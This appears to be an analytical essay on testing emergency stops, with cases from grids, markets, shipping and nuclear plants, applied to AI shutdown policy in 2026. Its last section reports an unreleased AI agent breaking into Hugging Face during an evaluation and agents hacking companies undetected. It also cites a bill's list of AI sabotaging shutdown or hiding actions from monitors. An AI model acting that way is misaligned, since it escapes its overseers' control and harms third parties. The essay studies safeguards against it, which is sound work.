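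Facebook's method for a messaging service is more useful. Maelstrom first sends new conversations to other data centres and, once few enough established ones are left, cuts them off. People stopping AI agents would need to follow the same order. In recent tests the first step took three minutes and the second took 61 minutes, partly because cutting everyone off at once would have overloaded the machines they reconnected to. Agents that nobody wants to reconnect shouldn't need that delay.

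### Facebook, 4 October 2021

The backbone is the private fibre network that links Facebook's data centres. During routine maintenance on 4 October 2021, someone issued a command meant to check the backbone's available capacity, but it took down every connection. Facebook had an audit tool to catch such mistakes, but a bug in the tool let the command through. Facebook (2021) published its account the next day.

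A second failure followed within moments. Facebook's smaller sites run DNS servers, which tell the rest of the internet where to find Facebook's services. If a site loses contact with the data centres, it withdraws its servers from the internet's routing system, because its own connection is probably faulty. With the backbone down, every site withdrew, so nobody could reach the DNS servers even though they were still running. Like the control rods at Browns Ferry, each site could have passed a test on its own, and the problem arose when they all acted together.

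Facebook's engineers had lost both their usual remote access to the data centres and the separate emergency connection. Many of their tools for investigating the problem had also failed because they depended on DNS. Facebook sent people to the buildings, but it had designed them to be hard to enter and the equipment to be hard to modify, even with physical access. The outage lasted six hours, according to 9to5Mac's *Facebook offers more details on Monday outage*.

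The drills helped with the last stage of the recovery. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and switching everything back on at once could have overloaded the electrical systems and caused new crashes. Engineers knew from storm drills how to bring the load back gradually, and the services returned without another system-wide failure. But no storm drill had simulated the loss of the backbone.

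Facebook had in effect written down this gap three years earlier. Veeraraghavan and colleagues state their assumption that a disaster affects only a fraction of the infrastructure, because hurricanes and earthquakes are local. That assumption doesn't cover a bad command to the backbone, whose effects aren't local. Hundreds of drain tests had rehearsed the loss of one part while the rest, including the network that carried the engineers' commands, kept working.

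Nobody can simulate the loss of the whole backbone without taking Facebook offline, but a drill could have covered the slowest part of the response. The organisers could pick one data centre, bar a team from using remote access or any tool that needs DNS, and time how long it takes someone to get inside and log in to a router. This would take a few people an afternoon.

The outage also shows that losing control of a system doesn't stop it. Facebook's engineers couldn't send commands to their data centres, yet the buildings still had power and the DNS servers were still working. If an AI company lost its network like this, agents that needed only the machines inside one building could keep running, and the stop command couldn't reach them. Somebody would have to go to the building and get past its security. Facebook thought its strict security was worth a slower recovery from a rare accident.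 That is reasonable for a social network, but the right balance might be different when the people trying to get in need to stop something dangerous.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a brokerage that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. It used an automated router called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. On the morning of 1 August 2012, SMARS began sending orders that no customer wanted. Knight took 45 minutes to stop it and lost more than $460 million. The SEC, the US financial regulator, describes these events in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

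The New York Stock Exchange was launching a new trading programme that day, and Knight had updated SMARS to take part. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held an old function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the order marker, or flag, that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg had originally counted shares as they were bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter elsewhere in the code without retesting Power Peg, so by 2012 the function would not stop when an order was complete.

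Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 e-mails to a group of Knight's staff. The e-mails referred to SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

After the opening, the eighth server turned 212 customer orders into millions, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen didn't display the limit, and exceeding it didn't block any trades. By the end, Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it didn't own.

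Knight had no procedure for such an incident. Its technology staff tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Orders were still arriving with the reused flag, so Power Peg started running on those servers too. If the eight servers had been sharing these orders equally, this multiplied the number reaching Power Peg by eight.

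Undoing a recent change is usually sensible, and Facebook's engineers fixed most of their service incidents that way. But it depends on a correct diagnosis, and Knight's staff had guessed wrong about which servers were faulty. Disconnecting SMARS would have worked whatever the cause. It would have been expensive, since SMARS alone accounted for about 1% of US trading in listed shares, and customers would have noticed. But Knight's loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes.

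Veeraraghavan and colleagues describe the opposite choice. A configuration change crashed Facebook's search software in one data centre. Staff detected the problem in two minutes and moved the traffic away in another seven. Finding the cause took 20 minutes, so moving the traffic first meant the fault affected users for nine minutes instead of about 22. Salem's owner similarly changed its procedures to tell operators to trip the reactor without first assessing the plant.

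The SEC concluded that Knight's staff had needed clear guidance on "when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market". A drill could have revealed within an hour that they lacked it. The organiser tells the people on duty that an account is growing by millions of dollars a second for no known reason, and asks who will disconnect the router. If they start debating possible causes, the company has learned that they need clearer guidance. Knight had an automatic stop that shut down certain strategies of one trading group when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, but it had not put one on the router.

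But a drill wouldn't have corrected the eighth server, and the cheapest remedy was to have a second technician check the installation. Knight had run a weekend disaster recovery test in October 2011, and it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks was still using the test data on Monday morning. Knight fixed that specific problem without asking whether other systems could also send bad orders. It later paid $12 million in the first case under a rule on firms' access to the markets, according to a press release from the SEC (2013).

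Of the cases so far, Knight's is the closest to a malfunctioning AI system, because the harm came from software taking many actions that each looked ordinary. Rolling back a poorly understood AI model could also fail in a similar way, because the team will have stopped thinking about the earlier version, which may have older permissions or lack a later safeguard.

### A stop that a whole market rehearses

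Knight had to stop only its own system, but US stock exchanges share a market-wide circuit breaker, which halts trading on all of them when the S&P 500 index of large companies falls far enough below the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

Many organisations have to act for a market-wide circuit breaker to work. A central data service receives the index every second and sends out a message when the index crosses a threshold. The exchanges then send a halt message for each share listed with them, and the options exchanges have to stop as well. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by a panel of exchanges and their advisers, describes the tests, which the central data services run four times a year. Each exchange has to join at least two. Brokers were only encouraged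 to take part until 2018, when the New York Stock Exchange made one test a year compulsory for a named group of its member firms.

The names came from Regulation SCI, a 2014 SEC rule on "systems compliance and integrity". It requires exchanges and other central market systems to test their backup arrangements at least once a year and to coordinate those tests across the industry. Each exchange must designate the firms it needs to run a fair and orderly market from its backup systems, and those firms must take part. The yearly test is about staying open after a disaster, but the New York exchange reused the list to rehearse a halt.

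While preparing for a test in June 2019 to rehearse the morning after a 20% fall, the organisers found that the exchanges had different plans for reopening. They also found that a central data service would have rejected some closing prices if the halt lasted until the end of the day. The exchanges agreed to open as they would on any other morning and tested this in September 2020. They decided not to repeat the test in 2021 because no special procedure remained. Using the emergency command for routine restarts similarly makes the emergency procedure the same as the ordinary one.

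Real halts then happened four times in ten days, as the coronavirus spread in March 2020. On 9, 12 and 16 March the index crossed the 7% threshold within six minutes of the opening, and on the 16th it took one second. The fourth halt came in the early afternoon of 18 March. Each time, the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call with the other exchanges and the regulators before the index crossed the threshold, and kept it open until trading resumed. More than 9,000 shares halted on time. All the stocks in the index were trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt.

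The small amount of trading that continued is a good guide to where the connections were weak. About 5,000 options trades went through after the four halts had started, and the exchanges cancelled them. CME, the Chicago exchange where futures on the index trade, didn't subscribe to the data feed that carried the halt messages. Its staff listened to the conference call and stopped trading by hand, about a minute late. About 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime, and those trades stood.

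The MWCB Working Group concluded that the circuit breaker had worked as intended and seemed to have calmed the market. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022), which made the rules permanent, agreed that it had worked as intended but found the evidence on calming inconclusive, partly because three of the halts came so soon after the opening that there was little earlier trading to compare. Conditions also favoured the people involved, who had hours of warning before the three morning halts because futures prices had already fallen to their overnight limit. Reopening was quickest after the fourth halt. Practice may have helped, but prices had also fallen more gradually that day than on the others.

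The SEC had held up the New York exchange's proposal because it didn't oblige the exchange itself to take part in tests or to keep checking that the design was still right. The final version requires both. The exchange must join every industry-wide test and keep records, and the exchanges must send the SEC an analysis within six months of any halt. The working group had suggested that member firms attest that they "are able to or have attempted to" handle the messages, which a firm could truthfully sign after trying and failing. The final rule instead requires firms in a test to tell the exchange if they couldn't process a message.

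Reviewing the design matters because tests of the halt messages don't reveal a trigger that has become outdated. The first version, in 1988, was set to halt trading after the Dow Jones index fell 250 points, which was then about 12%. Share prices rose so much that by 1996 a 250-point fall was only 4.5%. Regulators raised the trigger to 350 points, but the first halt, in October 1997, still came after a fall of just 4.5%, which the industry considered too small to justify it. The thresholds became percentages the next year.

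Even the market's drills leave a large gap in what is known. When the SEC approved the rules in 2022, no market fall had triggered the 20% halt, so nobody had data on how traders would react to one.

### Practising the restart

People are more willing to stop a system if they trust that it will start again, but restarting an electricity grid is hard. Most power stations need electricity from the grid to run the pumps and fans that get them going. After a complete blackout there is none, so operators carry out a black start, in which a few stations start on their own, usually with batteries or small diesel generators, and then supply the power to start the others.

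The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes the mandatory reliability standards for the US grid, requires grid operators to arrange tests, at least once every three calendar years, of each power station they rely on to restart the grid after a blackout. The station must start without help from the grid and then energise the equipment that passes its power on. Regional coordinators must also hold two restoration drills or simulations a year. Nobody blacks out a region to test the whole sequence, so most steps after the first are rehearsed rather than tested for real.

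Suppose a black-start station develops one hidden fault every ten years, the illustrative rate used earlier for the valve. With three years between tests, it would be out of action in about 14% of blackouts. A restoration plan that depended on a single station would therefore be fragile, however well the operators had rehearsed it.

These tests are more credible than a company's own drills because the company doesn't control all of the conditions. Google and Facebook chose their own dates and participants, and outsiders know only the findings they published. They have disclosed some embarrassing ones, but outsiders would not know about a drill that went badly and was kept private. The dates and list of firms for the market halt tests are fixed in advance, a regulator can ask for the records, and the 2021 report gives the number of trades that still went through. However, the public knows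 less about the routine tests than about the four real halts.

Stopping AI systems across the industry would require a drill like this, because no single company controls all of them. The first difficulty would be identifying the participants. Exchanges have to register with the SEC and know their members, but anyone can download some models, and nobody has a list of those who did. Smaller drills are possible, for example between one developer and the cloud companies that host its models. They would probably reveal at least one participant that, like CME, isn't on the automatic feed and relies on a phone call.

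AI systems also have no equivalent of the S&P 500 index. The exchanges had already tied the decision to halt trading to a number that everyone can see, so in March 2020 nobody had to argue about whether to stop. For AI systems, people would have to make that judgement on the day, so the drill would have to include the argument. The exchanges could also cancel 5,000 options trades afterwards, but if an AI agent deletes a customer's database in the minute before the last participant picks up the phone, nobody can cancel the deletion.

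## The harm a test can do and how often to test

Google accepted that its drills would sometimes cause real outages. In other industries drills have killed people, and some tests have left a safeguard switched off. A company that worries about hidden faults therefore can't simply test its emergency stop as often as possible.

Kim, Martorell and colleagues, in *Risk Effectiveness Evaluation of Surveillance Testing*, a paper sponsored by the NRC, sort the risks that a test adds at a nuclear plant into false trips, wear, mistakes in putting equipment back into service, and time out of action. With two more that concern people, the list is:

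- Accidents: someone gets hurt, or a service goes down, during the test.
- Time out of action: the safeguard can't respond to a real emergency while staff are testing it.
- Wear: each operation uses up some of the equipment's life, as with Salem's breakers.
- Disabled safeguards: staff forget to reopen a valve or reconnect a wire afterwards.
- False trips: the test sets off a shutdown that nobody wanted.
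- Habituation: people who hear many practice alarms assume that the next one is practice too.

### Twelve deaths in lifeboat drills and tests

A ship's lifeboats usually hang on wires from small cranes called davits, and crews practise lowering them with people aboard. The *Review of Lifeboat and Launching Systems' Accidents* (2001), by Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch, covers ten years of the branch's records of accidents with this equipment. It counts 12 seafarers killed and 87 injured, though the incidents in its appendix add up to slightly fewer injuries. All the accidents happened during drills or tests, with experienced seafarers doing or supervising the work.

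Lifeboats killed 12 of the 85 people who died, or 14%. Falls overboard and entering confined spaces also killed 12 each, and no other cause on the list killed more. MAIB gives the lifeboats' share as 16%, but that figure compares the 12 deaths with the 73 others.

Seven of the 12 died because a hook let go of the boat too early, six of them in one accident. International rules require newer ships to have hooks that can release a boat while its weight is still on them. A rotating piece called a cam holds the hook shut. If the crew doesn't fully reset the cam when hoisting the boat back after a drill, the hook can open by itself at any time before the boat next reaches the water. A drill can therefore cause an accident during the next drill or in an emergency.

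Crews sometimes override a safety device to finish a drill. *Container vessel "Nicolai Maersk", fatality during lifeboat drill, Auckland, 13 February 2001*, a report by New Zealand's Transport Accident Investigation Commission, describes a crew trying to hoist a lifeboat back into place. The winch motor kept cutting out on overload, so they closed its electrical contact by hand. This bypassed the limit switches that should have stopped the davit arms, and one person died.

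In the ten years MAIB covered, nobody reported under the UK rules that a ship had used its lifeboats to evacuate in an emergency. Ten years of one country's records are too little to measure the benefit of equipment needed so rarely, so this doesn't show that lifeboats are useless. Ships under other flags did use theirs, including the cruise ship *Sun Vista*, which everyone escaped in calm water in 1999.

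The drills were also damaging the confidence they should have built. MAIB had heard that some people no longer felt safe doing them. When a fire broke out in a ferry's engine room, the crew prepared the lifeboats, but the master sent passengers and some of the crew through a side door into tugs and rescue boats. He couldn't clearly explain why, and MAIB suspected that he didn't fully trust the lifeboats.

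MAIB advises organisers to expect equipment to fail during a test and to arrange the test so that the failure hurts nobody. Keeping people out of the boat while it is moving up or down would remove most of the danger, but an empty boat is harder to control, and launching one gives the crew less practice.

### Two closed valves at Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania. The steam generators carried heat away from the reactor, and three emergency pumps started automatically to keep them supplied. An operator saw that the pumps were running, but a closed valve on each of the two lines blocked the water, and the steam generators boiled dry in less than two minutes. Eight minutes into the accident, an operator found the closed valves and opened them.

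Staff had closed both valves two days earlier for a routine test of the emergency pumps, the only time the valves were supposed to be closed. The President's Commission, which investigated the accident under the mathematician John Kemeny, could not establish whether the valves were reopened after the test. If they were, someone may have closed them again by mistake, either from outside the control room or in the first moments of the accident.

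Two lights in the control room showed that the valves were closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. The Commission also found that staff did not systematically check the valves at shift changes, so several shifts could have passed without anyone looking.

The closed valves had no significant effect on the outcome. The reactor lost much of its cooling water through another valve, which stuck open for more than two hours, while the operators cut back the emergency supply because they thought the reactor had too much water. But the closed valves made the emergency pumps useless when they were needed, even though the testers could truthfully have recorded two days earlier that the pumps worked.

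Testing the two lines on different days, with different people, would make it less likely that one mistake disables both. It also reduces the time that ordinary faults leave both broken. Two independent spares, each tested yearly and each having one fault per ten years, are both broken about 0.33% of the time if staff test them together. The equations in *Unavailability Modeling and Analysis of Redundant Safety Systems* (1979), by Vaurio and Sciaudone of Argonne National Laboratory, imply about 0.21% if the tests are six months apart. The figure is lower because the two spares never reach the end of their yearly test interval at the same time.

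Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list two simpler mistakes, reconnecting a component wrongly and testing the wrong one. An engineer testing an AI system might make a similar mistake by setting the stop program to a dry run and forgetting to set it back. Every test should end with a second person checking such settings.

### When every alarm might be a drill

A shift supervisor at Three Mile Island testified that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room. During the accident, about 100 more went off within minutes, and one operator later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. These were standing alarms, not drills, so they are only indirect evidence about habituation to drills. But they do show that an alarm conveys little to people who see dozens of them on an ordinary day.

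Drills could have the same effect. If a company holds a surprise drill every month and has a real emergency once in 20 years, 240 of every 241 alarms are drills. An engineer who assumes that tonight's alarm is a drill will almost always be right.

Google tries to avoid this by marking its drill messages. A company could instead require engineers to take the same first steps for every alarm, whether or not they think it is real. An engineer would open the stop page, call the second approver and prepare the command before learning whether to send it. Her guess about the alarm would then matter much less, but this works only if those steps are quick and harmless.

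### The best interval between tests

Some of these harms can go into a formula. A hidden fault makes the safeguard unavailable for an average fraction λT/2 of the time, so frequent tests help. But if each test takes the safeguard out of action for a time τ (tau), testing itself makes it unavailable for a fraction τ/T, so frequent tests also hurt. Together:

average unavailability ≈ λT/2 + τ/T

Lofgren, Varcolik and Vesely (1981), in *Optimum Test Intervals for Online Testing*, written for the NRC, find the lowest point of this curve. The slope is λ/2 − τ/T², which is zero when:

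T = √(2τ/λ)

At that interval the two terms are equal, and the total is √(2λτ).

The valve with one fault per ten years has a λ of 0.1 a year. If each test puts it out of action for four hours (about 0.00046 of a year), the best interval between tests is √(2 × 0.00046/0.1) = 0.096 of a year, or about 35 days. At that interval, the valve is unavailable just under 1% of the time.

| Time between tests | Unavailable through hidden faults | Unavailable through testing | Total |
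|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.01% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| One week | 0.1% | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| 35 days | 0.48% | 0.48% | 0.96% |
| Three months | 1.2% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| One year | 5% | 0.05% | 5% |

Weekly tests would be worse than quarterly ones. Near the best interval, though, unavailability changes fairly slowly, and doubling or halving that interval raises it by only a quarter. This helps because nobody knows λ exactly. Lofgren and colleagues give an example in which the failure rate could be three times higher or lower than the best estimate. The best interval could then be anywhere between 894 and 2,828 hours, but testing every 1,633 hours adds no more than 20% to the unavailability if the higher rate is correct.

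Being able to interrupt a test also reduces the harm it can do. If staff or an automatic device can put the safeguard back into service when an emergency begins, τ shrinks to pτ, where p is the chance that this attempt fails. With p at 10%, the valve's best test interval falls from 35 days to 11, and its unavailability falls to 0.3%. Making a test easy to abandon therefore makes each test safer and allows more frequent testing.

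The formula assumes that an emergency is no more likely during a test than at any other time. That is often wrong. The operators at Chernobyl, for example, were running a test when they lost control of the reactor. If an emergency is ten times as likely during a test, each hour of testing counts as ten, and the best interval between tests of the valve rises to about 110 days.

### If the test can break the safeguard

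The effect of test damage depends on whether anyone notices it. Suppose that 5% of tests break the valve, the staff see this at once, and repairs take three days. The average test then puts the valve out of action for 7.6 hours instead of four. The best interval between tests lengthens to 48 days, and the unavailability rises to 1.3%.

If the damage goes unnoticed until the next test, the best interval doesn't change. Suppose 1% of tests end with someone leaving a valve closed, as may have happened at Three Mile Island. At any moment there is a 1% chance that the last test disabled the safeguard, whether that test was yesterday or last year. This adds one percentage point to every total in the table, so the best result is about 2% instead of 1%. More testing can't reduce this added risk, because each test can introduce a new mistake as well as correct an old one. The risk falls only if testers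 make fewer mistakes or a separate check finds them sooner.

A test can also miss a fault. If staff overlook a broken valve one time in ten, some faults last for two or more test intervals, and the best interval falls to about 32 days under Vaurio and Sciaudone's equations. *Human error considerations in determining the optimum test interval* accounts for both this mistake and that of leaving a good safeguard in a bad state, and solves for the interval that gives the highest availability or the lowest cost.

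Wear is harder to include because it makes λ rise with every test. Kim and colleagues modelled the emergency diesel generators at a nuclear plant. In their model, monthly tests removed more risk than they added for about five years after an overhaul (61 tests), and quarterly tests for about 28 years (111 tests). These figures are rough because the inputs came from several different reliability studies, but the benefit clearly ended much sooner with monthly testing.

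Tests can also cause false trips. Staff at boiling water reactors periodically close the valves on the main steam lines to check that they work. From reports on 30 reactors in 1985, Kim and colleagues estimated that each test had a 6.7% chance of causing a disturbance that would lead to a reactor trip or require one. As tests become rarer, the risk from these disturbances falls, while the risk from undetected faults grows. Quarterly tests did about three times as much good as harm, but tests less than about 50 days apart did more harm than good.

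One plant was testing every two weeks, and by this estimate it would have been safer with fewer tests. The 6.7% is probably somewhat too high, however, because the calculation assumed that every plant tested quarterly. Some tested more often, so the same number of disturbances was spread over more tests.

### If each test costs money or lives

Suppose that a test costs c, that the stop is needed d times a year on average, and that a failure when it is needed costs K. The yearly cost of testing is c/T, and the yearly cost of failed stops is dK times the unavailability. Minimising the sum gives:

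T = √(2(τ + c/(dK))/λ)

The cost of a test therefore acts like extra time out of action. If a test costs $20,000, an emergency comes once in 20 years and a failed stop would cost $100 million, then c/(dK) is 0.004 of a year, or 35 hours. This is far more than the four hours the valve is actually unavailable. The best interval becomes about 109 days, and the unavailability is about 1.7%. The owner accepts a less reliable valve because testing more often would cost more than it saved in accidents. *Optimal Test Interval for a Monotone Safety System* (Aven, 2009) sets up the general problem for a system of many parts, with separate costs for tests, downtime and repairs.

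The same calculation works for lives. Suppose a ship with 25 people aboard needs its lifeboats once in 1,000 years, and everyone dies if the boats fail. If one drill in 10,000 kills someone, c/(dK) is again 0.004 of a year, and the best interval is again 109 days. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the crew's need for practice. But it shows why making drills safer matters even to someone who cares only about emergencies, since safer drills are worth holding more often.

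The formula also works for the software company that makes ten releases a day, each with a 0.1% chance of breaking the stop. If a test takes the stop out of service for five minutes, the best interval is 20 hours, and the stop would be unavailable about 0.8% of the time. If the test also interrupts a service that customers depend on, that interruption will usually matter far more than the five minutes without the stop, and the best interval will be longer.

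### Small tests often or full tests rarely

An owner can set separate intervals for small and full tests. Suppose a full test of the valve takes it out of action for 24 hours, while a small one takes 15 minutes and reveals 80% of the faults. With full tests alone, the best interval is 85 days and the valve is unavailable 2.3% of the time. With both, the formula gives a small test about every ten days and a full one about every 191 days. This cuts unavailability to 1.3% with fewer than half as many full tests.

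This result favors frequent small tests, and a mishap in a small test usually does little damage. But the result depends on the 80% figure. Salem's weekly exercise of its breakers never used the device the automatic signal relied on. Testing one control rod at a time at Browns Ferry could not reveal that the pipes had no room for the water from all the rods at once.

Full tests also get faster with repetition, as Facebook's drain tests did, but the formula treats τ as fixed. If a company runs a full test only every few years, more has changed since the last one, fewer staff remember it, and the test is more likely to go badly. Managers may then conclude that full tests are dangerous and postpone the next one. So the calculation probably makes rare full tests look better than they are.

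A stricter view is that a stop too disruptive to test has a design defect. Whatever makes the test so disruptive, such as a long restart or lost work, will also make people hesitate in an emergency, when they can't be sure the alarm is real. MAIB came close to this view on lifeboats. It recommended that the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, study whether ships still need them, and that any future launching system work reliably in training as well as in emergencies. On this view, the owner of an untestable stop should pay for faster restarts, or split the system into parts that staff can stop separately, before debating how often to test.

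The argument is persuasive for most software, where engineers can usually redesign the restart, but it is weaker where the stop depends on the force that does the damage.

### Stops that work only once

Explosive shears use a charge to drive a blade through a cable or pipe. Firing them uses up the charge and destroys whatever they cut, so the owner no longer has the device that passed the test. The powder canisters that suppress explosions in factories have the same problem, and so, to a lesser extent, do inflatable liferafts. The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) explains that crews seldom deploy liferafts because specialists have to service and repack them afterwards. It also warns that liferafts aren't safer than lifeboats just because they have fewer accidents.

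Owners of one-use devices test the parts they can without using up the device. To check that the wires are connected, they can send a current through the firing circuit that is too weak to fire the charge. They can also disconnect the charge and check that the real command delivers enough current to fire it, though someone then has to reconnect it and could make the same kind of mistake as at Three Mile Island. They replace charges before they reach a set age and fire samples from the same batch.

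Samples give weaker evidence than people often assume. If 30 charges from a batch all fire, the failure rate could still be almost 10% at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 successes in a row, and few owners will buy 300 charges to protect one pipe. The samples may also have spent years on a dry shelf while the installed charge sat in heat or damp. Firing the old charges after replacing them is better because they aged where they were installed, and it costs little because the owner would have discarded them anyway.

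Adding a second device that works differently helps more than getting a better estimate of the first device's failure rate. If explosive shears fail 5% of the time and a regularly tested ordinary valve fails 1% of the time, independently of the shears, both fail in about one emergency in 2,000. The owner can also use the valve first in most emergencies and keep the shears for when the valve fails.

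Few ways of stopping an AI system have to be one-use. A company could design a chip with a fuse that permanently disables it on command, and the manufacturer would have to blow the fuses on a sample from each batch to test them. Deleting every copy of a model is also irreversible, but engineers can practise on a worthless stand-in stored in the same places, with the same backups and permissions, and then check whether any copy survived.

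## AI shutdown in 2026: what has been required, promised and tried

By early December 2026, politicians in Washington and Sacramento had proposed requiring AI companies to be able to shut down their models, but none of these proposals had become law. Most of the debate has been about who may order a shutdown. Whether the rules require testing beforehand matters at least as much, because without tests a fault can go unnoticed until the order comes.

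### The breach at Hugging Face

The federal proposal was prompted by an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026, in which an autonomous agent built on its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that, according to OpenAI, this happened during an internal evaluation that prompts models to attempt advanced hacking. OpenAI had not released the model involved. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that the company called the incident "unprecedented".

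Other incidents came to light over the following weeks. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites AI agents that had worked to hack other companies, sometimes for months before anyone noticed. A fast stop command helps little when detection is that slow. If a company takes 60 days to notice an agent, stopping it in a minute instead of an hour shortens the incident by less than 0.1%.

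OpenAI responded by expanding the monitoring of its internal agents, tightening security and slowing its research, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN 79*. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that Astra, an internal model it planned to release, might be the first to reach "critical" hacking ability under the company's own safety rules. It paused internal uses of Astra that didn't meet the new security standards.

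The pause is some evidence against the view that companies won't stop a valuable model. But OpenAI chose which uses to pause and when, and no customers were relying on them. The measures listed in the newsletter don't include a rehearsal of an emergency stop.

OpenAI's rules for suspected incidents reportedly give staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, with automatic shutdown as a goal. A fixed window is an improvement on Knight Capital, which had no procedure, but half an hour is a long time for software. Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second, or 2.7 million in 30 minutes. The result also depends on what happens if staff have no answer when the window closes. Stopping the agents by default can cause an unnecessary outage if someone misses a call, while letting them keep running can allow more harm.

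Outside assessments of company promises have mostly looked at plans. The *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies, concluded that none had shown a credible plan for preventing loss of control, and gave none more than a D for existential safety. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Anthropic to restore commitments to pause that it had weakened in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules. A company can change a stopping rule it wrote itself, possibly just when the rule has become expensive to follow.

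### What the federal bill would require

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. It applies to an AI system if its training used more than $100 million worth of computing, the company offers it to others, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

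Read literally, the revenue condition would exempt a new model in its first calendar year, because the model earned nothing the year before. It would also exempt a model that a company uses only internally. The Department of Homeland Security could close both gaps when it updates these definitions each year, but as written the bill would not have covered the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face.

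The bill has something to offer at each link of the shutdown path, though much more at some than at others.

**Detecting.** Companies would have no duty to watch for trouble. They would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The term takes in four kinds of event:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage
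- the system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary of Homeland Security would first have to determine that an incident "has occurred", so a forecast of harm would not be enough. If a system resisted shutdown, that would itself count as an incident, so the government would not have to wait for deaths. If officials learn of an incident from the company's report, consultation may start 15 days late. In practice, the company's own staff would nearly always have to make the first decision. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider an order within 48 hours, but would have to obey it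 in the meantime.

The bill would require each company to maintain the ability to stop inference (running a trained model to produce answers), cut off end users' access, suspend particular accounts and "shut down" the system. It doesn't define "shut down". A company could take it to mean closing the model to customers, or stopping every copy, agent and scheduled job the model has started, so nobody can say what would count as passing a test.

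Sponsors and reporters describe a power to order a shutdown, but the bill sets no deadline for completing one. After an order, the company must do three other things "as soon as practicable": preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its activity data, notify users, and confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order. The phrase covers the shutdown only indirectly, because a company can't truthfully confirm a shutdown that hasn't happened.

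The fines may be too small to make a company comply quickly. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion over a year. A company that earns more than that from the system could lose less by paying than by switching it off. The Attorney General could also take the company to court, but a court case takes time.

The bill's best provision would require Homeland Security to check a company's claim that it has obeyed, through an audit, activity data, an on-site inspection or some other forensic review. An operator's word would not be enough, which is the lesson of the pressure and level gauges at Philadelphia. The Secretary would then have to tell Congress the reason for the order, the actions ordered and the company's name, but wouldn't have to include how long the stop took or what kept running. Freedom of information laws would not apply to non-public information that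 companies submit, so the public might never learn those details.

### No test before the order

The bill doesn't require companies to test their shutdown procedures before an emergency. Homeland Security could perhaps add a test when it writes the detailed rules, which are due 90 days after the bill becomes law. Within 180 days, it would also have to publish voluntary standards for shutting down these systems. Its power to demand documents would cover the records of any drill a company had held.

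Incidents count only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is a deliberate search for a system's weaknesses). A company could therefore run a drill without worrying that a bad result would bring a federal order. But it would also have no duty to report that its model had sabotaged the shutdown in a drill, which the government would want to know before it had to rely on a real shutdown.

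The second is a grace period. A technical defect isn't a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This protects a company that tests its stop, finds an expired password and replaces it in time. It protects a company that never tests at least as well, because the 30 days start only at discovery, even if the stop has been broken for three years. Under such a rule, the breaker fault at Salem could have avoided being a violation for as long as tests failed to exercise the faulty device.

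Under the House bill, the government would first get reliable information about a shutdown from the audit after it had ordered one. A required test, like those for black-start power stations, would provide that information earlier.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November, which gives him more influence over the next Congress's agenda, and Democrats will control both chambers. But before the elections, President Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost its majority, as Giella (2026) recalls in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*.

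Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to introduce his own kill switch bill on 16 September. There was no timetable for a vote on it, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. The Senate then blocked his attempt to speed up the bill, according to Mark (2026) in *Senate BLOCKS AI ‘kill switch’ bill*.

### California and the word "ongoing"

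California has come closer to requiring a test. Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September that gave officials until 16 November to advise him on changes to the state's AI safety laws. One proposal they were to consider was a kill switch for the most advanced models, with an independent body verifying "on an ongoing basis" that it works. That verification would amount to a proof test.

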